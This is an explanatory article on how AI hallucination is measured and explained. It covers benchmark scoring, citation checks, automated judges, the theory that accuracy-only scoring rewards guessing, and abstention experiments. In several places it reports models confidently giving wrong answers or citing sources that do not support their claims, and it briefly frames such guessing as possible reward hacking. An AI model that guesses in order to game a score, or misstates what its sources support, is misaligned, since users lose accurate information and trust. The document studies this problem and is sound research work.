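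The hallucination rate also depends on how much the model reasons before it answers, which users can often set. The December leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% on its medium setting. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported 11% for Carbon at its release and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's two figures may differ because the settings were different, and anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should include the setting.

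### From barely above zero to 67

When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date | Test version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
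| April 2026 | 1 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | 1 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1 in late October 2026. The new version removed saturated and already public questions, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so some models must have lost considerably more than 2. A model that drops a few points between versions has not necessarily become worse. The overall rise is still real, because scores kept rising within the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 came out, and Fable 5.2 reached 67 within weeks.

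The leading models improved mostly by knowing more. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of just under 50%. Fable 5.2 answered more than twice as many correctly, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was at least as likely as Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.2, because the questions it missed are presumably harder than those the older model missed. Even so, the result fits the argument by Yona and colleagues that models have gained facts faster than awareness of what they don't know.

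Google's latest models are an exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% in April, while Argon and Carbon are both at about 4%, and the new questions can't explain a fall that large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names lower hallucination as one of two main reasons for that model's gains on the company's overall index. Carbon could not have reached its rate by refusing every question, since it got at least 45% of them right. The scores don't show how many more it would have got right if it had refused less often, so part of the improvement may have meant giving fewer useful answers.

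### Choosing a metric

The choice of metric should start with the intended use. An evaluator must first decide how many correct answers it would take to make up for one wrong answer, given how severe the harm could be and how likely anyone is to notice the error. That number is the penalty p. The evaluator then finds the shares of correct and wrong answers, preferably in the relevant field, and subtracts p times the wrong share from the correct share. A model that always abstained would score zero, so a negative score means users would be better off with no answer than with the model's answers.

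The penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores higher. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 beats Carbon. With a penalty of 9, which might suit questions about drug doses, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Carbon scores at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24, if Voss's figures are right. Carbon overtakes Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 3.5, or lower if Carbon's accuracy is above 45%. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its instructions stated the higher penalty, so a careful assessor would rerun the test with those instructions instead of relying on the published counts.

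Results by field are also worth checking. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so the overall winner was not the best choice for a medical chatbot. A private set of questions like those real users will ask is even better. A few hundred questions are enough to distinguish a model with a 2% error rate from one with a 12% rate, but not from one with a 3% rate.

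The hallucination rate is misleading on its own because it rewards refusal. A model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September 2026 was 1%, held by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The net score rewards refusal less, but Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36 in the first results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index now counts accuracy and the absence of hallucination separately, giving accuracy twice the weight. Under that formula, a model that refused every question would still get a third of the test's credit.

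Accuracy alone is misleading because it treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad, which encourages guessing. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 on its high setting had an accuracy of 39%, compared with 16% for the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly, while Haiku did so on about 22%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with search, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer.

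Both tests also use only one wording for each question. Jackson and colleagues ran theirs ten times on a sample of models and found that the total scores hardly changed. The totals are therefore stable, but a model might still give a different answer to a patient who asked about tarvexol in different words. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the answers it gave most consistently were more often right, but they also kept the wording fixed. AA-Symmetry, a separate test from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's choice between options stays consistent when someone rewords the options or negates the question. An assessor can similarly write several versions of each important question and give credit only if the model gets all of them right.

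The last danger is contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. SimpleQA Verified is more exposed because all 1,000 of its questions are public. Artificial Analysis keeps the 3,000 questions it scores in version 1.1 private and publishes a separate sample. When version 1.1 came out, the average net score of 86 models was only 0.2 points lower on the public sample than on the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public sample, its developer has probably trained it on those questions, deliberately or not.

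## Checking whether answers are supported by their sources

Closed-book tests compare short answers with an answer key. Most real answers are several sentences long and have no key, but many cite sources. An evaluator can test whether these answers are grounded by splitting them into single claims and comparing each claim with the source cited for it. This catches unsupported statements that a reader would probably miss.

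### Five claims and three citations

Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer about tarvexol, with its sources in parentheses:

> Tarvexol relieves nerve pain and interacts badly with alcohol (leaflet). Adults can take up to 40 mg a day (side-effects page). In a trial, it worked better than a placebo (trial report). Patients can stop taking it at any time without reducing the dose first.

The evaluator first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. This means separating the two claims in the first sentence and replacing "it" in the third sentence with "tarvexol". For each claim, the evaluator then finds the relevant passage in the cited source and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

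| Claim | Cited source | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvexol relieves nerve pain | Leaflet | Lists nerve pain as the drug's use | Supported |
| Tarvexol interacts badly with alcohol | Leaflet | Warns against drinking | Supported |
| The adult maximum is 40 mg a day | Side-effects page | Gives no dose | Not addressed |
| Tarvexol beat a placebo in a trial | Trial report | Found no difference | Contradicted |
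| Patients can stop without reducing the dose | None | – | No citation |

Two measures summarize the result:

citation precision = claims that the cited source supports ÷ claims with a citation = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

citation coverage = claims with a citation ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Multiplying them gives the share of all claims that have real support, which is 40%. An evaluator needs both measures, because a model that cited a source only for its safest claim would have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 20%. (LaMDA's groundedness metric needed a companion measure for a similar reason.)

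The scores depend on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. Counting the first sentence as one claim would lower precision from 50% to 33% without any change to the answer. The scores also weight all claims equally. The 40 mg claim fails but is true, while the uncited advice about stopping could be the most dangerous sentence in the answer. Anyone using these scores for a safety decision should therefore look at which claims failed.

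### Tests that supply the document

Google's FACTS suite has four tests, which cover answering from a supplied document, from memory, and with web search, and answering questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that people wrote the requests for the document test, which ask a model to summarize, rewrite or answer questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The instructions tell the model to use only the document. Two other language models, prompted to act as judges, then check whether the document supports everything in the response. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. The judges also fail responses that avoid the question, such as a summary of wind energy that says only that it is clean but has some challenges.

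Failing a response for a single unsupported claim makes scores look low. If every response contains 20 claims and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, only about 67% of responses will pass. A FACTS Grounding score of 69% could therefore come from a model whose claims are nearly all supported.

The table shows some of the suite's launch results, from December 2025, as percentages of responses that passed.

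| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, an average of 68.8% across the four tests. It recalled far more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored five points lower with a supplied document, a gap larger than the margins of error. Better recall therefore did not bring better grounding in this case. GPT-5 mini recalled little but stayed much closer to the document than OpenAI's o3, which recalled a good deal and often strayed.

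A model summarizing a supplied document has all the facts it needs and only has to select from them without adding or distorting anything. The FACTS annotators also avoided requests that required expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. To answer an open question, by contrast, a model has to remember or find the facts, choose a suitable source, and state details that the source contains, and it can go wrong at each step.

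The search scores can't be compared directly with the memory scores, because the two tests use different questions. The search test also grades only a short final answer against a key, so it shows whether the answer is correct but not whether the pages the model found support it.

The software company Vectara runs a summarization leaderboard. Each model summarizes a set of articles, and a program called HHEM-2.3 checks each summary for material the article does not support. According to dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the set contains over 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and the leaderboard ranks more than 100 models. Vectara keeps the articles private, so developers can't train their models on them.

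Vectara introduced this collection as a larger and much harder replacement for its original one, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's rate on the old articles therefore can't be compared with another model's rate on the new ones. Vectara's "hallucination rate" is a share of summaries, so it can't be compared with the rate in AA-Omniscience either. The leaderboard measures groundedness, although dev.co describes it as a ranking of factual accuracy.

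### What web search does to the error rate

Few users supply a document with their question. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test how models do when they have to provide their own sources. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

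For the first three fields, an automated pipeline built around GPT-5 mini extracts claims and searches the web for each cited source. It opens the full text where it can, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words that seem most relevant. A claim passes only if the source exists as described and fully supports it. In programming, where models rarely cite anything, the judge instead checks for invented software. For example, a response fails if it calls "read_jsonl", a function that the data library pandas does not have.

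Fan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of claims that fail (or of responses, in programming), which again differs from the AA-Omniscience definition. The pipeline extracts only claims that have a citation, so the rate measures citation precision but not coverage. The pipeline would have excluded the fifth claim about tarvexol because it had no citation.

They ran two models both with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of claims or responses that failed.

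| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search cut the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%, and cut that of GPT-5.2 by almost three-tenths, to 38%. The widely quoted figure of 30% is the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, but the paper's list of contributions gives "~30%" for both models.

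The failure rate rose slightly in two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, but these rises are probably noise. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked at most five claims per response, so each of those figures is based on no more than 1,500 claims. The programming figures are based on 600 responses. GPT-5.2's error rate on law also rose by almost five points when it reasoned at medium rather than low effort, then fell by eight points at high effort, so a change of two points means little. The evidence doesn't show that search makes answers worse in any field, or that it helps in every field.

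The size of the effect depends on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search answers 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, close to the maximum possible given the faults in that test. Search nearly solves short questions with one indisputable answer. HalluHard asks for detailed explanations, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. It also requires models to cite sources, which is harder without search because the model has to produce exact references from memory. Some of the improvement therefore comes from being able to look up references, and a model that answered without citing anything might gain less from search.

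In law, medicine and research, failure rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. On research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, depending on the model. In programming, the failure rate fell, probably because follow-up questions tended to be narrower. A test with only one question per conversation would miss both trends.

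Fan and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and developers have since replaced both models, so the exact rates are out of date. The comparison is still useful because it tests the same model on the same opening questions, with and without search.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

The HalluHard paper says that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The cited paper exists, and the citation gives the correct authors and year. But its authors required answers that would not change over time, so the source contradicts the claim. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

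Search removes most invented references, but it removes fewer errors in which a claim cites a real source that doesn't support it. For research questions, the share of claims with this second kind of error is the share that failed for any reason minus the share with a bad reference.

| Model | Bad reference (% of claims) | Real source, no support (% of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 |
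| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely cited a paper that didn't exist, but almost half of its claims still lacked support from the paper they cited. It gave more real citations than it did without search, and the share of these that failed to support their claims fell from about two-thirds to about half. A user who opened its links would nearly always find a real paper, and could easily take this as a sign that the claim was sound.

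Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's details are harder to get right than its title because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then have only the title and a short extract, and fill in the rest with plausible details. This may also partly explain why Claude had a lower error rate than GPT-5.2. Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to open and read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

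Models have trouble with obscure subjects even in short answers. In a separate experiment with 350 questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models often abstained when the item was invented but tended to guess when it was real and obscure. An evaluator who tests a model only with invented items could therefore overestimate how well it recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

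### Errors by the automated judge

All these tests depend on automated judges, because checking by hand is slow. Two graduate students needed around 10 hours to check the claims in 10 HalluHard responses. The judges also make mistakes, and it can be hard to tell from a single agreement figure how serious those mistakes are.

The FACTS developers compared candidate judges for the document test with human ratings of 320 responses. The percentages in *The FACTS Leaderboard* imply that people considered 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two judges they chose, caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5, the other, caught 46 but wrongly rejected 69. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%, both below the 79% that a judge would have scored by approving every response.

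The developers sensibly chose judges using a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. But the judges' errors also shift the published scores. On this sample, the average grounding score from the two judges would have been 70%, compared with 79% from human raters. If the judges are as strict with newer models, the scores in the FACTS table are several points too low. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a response is grounded.

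Even comparisons between models need some care, because models tend to favor their own output when judging. FACTS uses judges from two companies to reduce this bias. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 ranked second and third on the document test they were judging. Small leads over models from other companies therefore deserve some suspicion, although the rankings don't prove favoritism.

HalluHard's judge did better when checking single claims, which is an easier task. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two human raters agreed with each other on support 93% of the time, so some of the disagreement is over what counts as support. SAFE, an older automated checker that reads only the short extracts in search results, reached 82%. It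 rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the extract left out a point that was in the full text.

In law, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those about support. That figure may be too high, because the reviewer was responding to the judge's verdict. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or programming.

The judge made mistakes in both directions. It rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645, not 644. In a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri", it accepted a claim that the court had set a general rule about puns, but the human reviewer found no such rule in the opinion. Errors like these probably don't explain the effect of search. If the judge were wrong at random on 12% of research claims, Claude Opus 4.5's measured rates of 84% and 30% would correspond to true rates of about 95% and 23%, so the true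 improvement would be larger than measured. Systematic errors would be more worrying, for example if the judge could match claims with encyclopedia pages more easily than with technical papers.

A company that uses an automated judge on its own model should have people label a sample of the same kind of answers. It should count separately how many unsupported claims the judge misses and how many supported claims it rejects. For questions about drug doses, the missed claims matter more.

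### Wrong sources and claims that need several

Even a perfect judge would approve the 80 mg answer that cites the outdated leaflet. Some sources in these tests could also be outdated. HalluHard builds its medical questions from guidelines that were public before 2023, and medical bodies revise their guidelines. An answer could represent an old guideline accurately and still give advice that doctors have abandoned. For serious uses, an evaluator should also check who published each source, whether a newer version exists, and whether the source's claims match an independent reference.

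A judge may reject a correct claim because it combines several sources. One FACTS search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which is 5,821. Probably no single page contains that number, so a judge that checked one page at a time would find no support for it. A better procedure would check each birth year against its own source and then check the addition. HalluHard's instructions for extracting legal claims pair each claim with a single authority, so a correct conclusion that depends on two court decisions together could fail against each of them. Lawyers and doctors often need to combine sources in this way. When evaluating such claims, an evaluator should give the judge all the cited passages at once and have a person review the rejections.

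## Finding out why a model states falsehoods

A false answer can have several causes. A model that wrongly gives 60 mg as the maximum dose of tarvexol may never have encountered the right figure. It may have learned a wrong one, or it may have the right one stored and fail to produce it. Or it may lack the figure and guess anyway, because its training rewarded guesses. Each cause needs a different fix, and a hallucination rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

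In the best-known account, from September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that pretraining makes models produce errors, and that the usual way of scoring tests then encourages models to guess. They prove the argument about pretraining. The argument about scoring combines a simple proof with a claim about how companies develop models, and the evidence for that claim is mixed.

### Errors that pretraining produces

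Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. They prove that:

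error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − calibration gap

The factor of two comes from how the sorting task weights errors. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, that statement's probability is above the cutoff, so the model writes it at least that often. The same statement's weight in the sorting task is only half the cutoff, because errors make up only half of the task. The model can also wrongly reject a true statement by giving it too little probability. When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of the missing probability goes to errors.

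The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes this gap toward zero because, if the total were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would improve the model's predictions.

Birthdays show how the bound works. Suppose a model's training data doesn't include a person's birthday, and the model gives each date the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, which is slightly higher. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and its sorting is wrong half the time. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and the calibration gap is zero. The bound is 2 × 50% − 2/364, or 99.5%. When the model writes a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. If only a fifth of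 the questions concern people like this and the model gets all the other birthdays right, the sorting error falls to 10% and the bound falls to 19.5%.

Nobody can list the facts missing from a training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. If someone deleted one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text no longer contained that birthday. A new question of the same kind therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday that the text doesn't contain. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound becomes:

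error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − calibration gap

N is the number of mentions. With 100 million mentions, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, minus any calibration gap. With only 1,000, the third term would exceed 100% and the bound would be meaningless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can be as low as about 20% in this example, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

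The bound uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many other facts are missing from it. A model may still remember every one of these facts. Country capitals appear constantly in training text, so models rarely get them wrong.

An earlier version of this result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions or "I don't know" responses. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts seen once increased. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which worsened the model's calibration. In some cases this halved hallucination, as the calibration term would allow. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training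 Data* (2026) concludes that one can estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts of the training data.

Some errors have other causes. Authors publicize their papers in many places, so few references should appear only once in training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work published in *Nature*, that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models are also poorly suited to counting letters, because they process text in multi-letter tokens. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. The proof also does not cover falsehoods that models learn from their training text.

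The bound applies to pretrained models before any post-training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated by the theorem's definition. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, so they have to explain why it persists after post-training.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

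Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

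Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues published, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues later told both models never to abstain, the newer one was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining more often.

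Their remedy is to take p points off for a wrong answer, the same kind of penalty that Wei and colleagues described for SimpleQA. Answering then earns q − p(1 − q) on average, where q is the model's chance of being right. To make answering break even at a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets t − p(1 − t) = 0, which gives:

p = t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering then beats abstaining only when q is above t. The last three columns of the table show the average score for answering at different confidence levels.

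| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in each question, so that the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also want penalties in the mainstream tests, because developers compete on those and a few extra hallucination tests would not change the incentive to guess.

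*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

### What happens when the penalty is stated

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. But at a penalty of zero, the researchers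 used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers, so that gain did not come from abstaining.

With one exception, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

In other tests, models responded even less to penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical exam questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained. With a penalty of 25, the paper's example, answering is worthwhile only above 96% confidence, yet the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Some models did respond on harder, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on about 21% of them when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

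Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. Without it, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is responding to the stakes.

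The small models had some useful information about their own accuracy but used it poorly when deciding whether to answer. Moon asked them whether their answers were correct, adjusted the resulting confidence scores using labeled examples, and had a program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models under the "I abstain" instruction answered only 7%. The adjustment did not always work on a different set of questions. These results may not hold for frontier models, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* experiment.

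Ordinary scoring still rewards guessing, which is simple arithmetic, but this gives less reason to expect that stating a penalty in the prompt will be enough to change a model's behavior. Penalties during training may work better. Moon cites experiments in which models trained under one fixed penalty outperformed an external threshold when penalties were high.

It is harder to show that scoring caused the guessing in the first place. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that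 have no answer. The model is about equally ignorant in both cases, so missing knowledge can't explain a difference in how often it guesses.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, incentives affect the style of what a model generates but can't stop it from generating. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more likely. OpenAI's two small models abstained on 1% and 52% of the same questions, and users would notice that difference whether or not abstaining counts as a choice. The objection would be stronger if models had no internal signal of what they know, but they appear to have one.

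### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) looked for such a signal in GPT-4o. The researchers had the model answer questions and derived a confidence score from the probabilities it gave its answers. They then let it abstain. The confidence score predicted abstention better than the other measures they compared. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

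In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how features, which are groups of internal signals, influenced one another and the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One set of features, active by default when someone asked a question, pushed the model toward replying that it couldn't answer. When a question named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppressed that set and the model answered. For an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features, the model stated that Batkin played chess.

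The mechanism can go wrong when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default. This would also explain the HalluHard finding that models often abstained on invented items but guessed about real, obscure ones, since an invented name would be unfamiliar.

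The tracing covered a few examples in one model that Anthropic has since replaced, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. However, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) reports similar recognition signals in other companies' models, and shows that adjusting those signals could make the models refuse or hallucinate. Together these studies suggest that recognizing a name can lead a model to guess even when it lacks the fact it was asked for.

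### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming problems, where an automatic check rewards a correct answer and typically gives nothing for a wrong one or an abstention. If the incentive account is correct, this training could encourage guessing on questions of fact.

Some results from 2025 fit that prediction. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published that April, includes results on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures.

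| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

All three are reasoning models, and o1 is the oldest. OpenAI's hallucination rate appears to be a share of all questions, unlike the rate in AA-Omniscience. If so, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of the questions and o3 to only 8%. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said it needed more research to find the cause. It described o4-mini as a smaller model with less knowledge of the world.

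Later models show that training for reasoning doesn't have to produce this effect. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model also reasons, yet its error rate on SimpleQA was about a third of o4-mini's. By December 2026 reasoning was standard in leading models, but their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from about 4% to 57%. Differences in how companies reward or penalize abstention during training could explain much of that range, but companies disclose too little to confirm it.

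Reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer, as with counting the letters in "DEEPSEEK". Reasoning cannot recover a birthday the model never stored, so on such questions the model still has to abstain, search or guess.

### Rephrasing the question

Outside assessors usually can't inspect a model's internal features, but they can use a diagnostic test from Kim and colleagues that only requires rewording questions. The assessor rewords a question the model got wrong in about ten ways, keeping the meaning the same and adding no hints, and runs each version with little or no randomness in the model's choice of words. If any version produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact but failed to use it the first time, which Kim and colleagues call a "semantic illusion". If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation", a narrower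 use of the term than NIST's, and conclude that the fact is probably missing or inaccessible. If no version produces the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

For tarvexol, an assessor might ask for the maximum daily dose in several wordings, such as "the most an adult can safely take in 24 hours." If three of the ten answers are the correct 40 mg, the model has stored the dose but can't produce it reliably. If all ten are 60 mg, it may have learned a false figure. If the answers are wrong and scattered, it more likely has no figure. The published test doesn't distinguish between a false figure and no figure. That distinction is inferred from how models guess, and a model with no information can also repeat a single guess.

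Ten versions give fairly stable results. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, labels based on ten versions agreed well with labels based on 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a single right answer can be luck. Ten random guesses will almost certainly include the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but have less than a 3% chance of including the right birthday. The typical question in the "semantic illusion" group produced a right answer in only 13% to 17% of its 30 versions. An assessor should therefore record how many versions succeed and use questions with many possible answers. Further versions can reveal a fact that the first ten missed, so the test gives an upper limit on how much is missing.

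Kim and colleagues applied the test to errors by two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with and without an instruction allowing the model to answer "I don't know".

| What the versions produced | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| No right answer, no doubt expressed | 36% | 4% |
| No right answer, some doubt expressed | 2% | 32% |

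The models could therefore produce the right answer under some other wording in more than 60% of cases. Most of the remaining errors became expressions of doubt when the instruction allowed it, which supports the view that models often have some sign that they lack the answer but don't report it unprompted. The 32% comes from a lenient count, though, because a single doubtful reply among all the versions put a question in that group.

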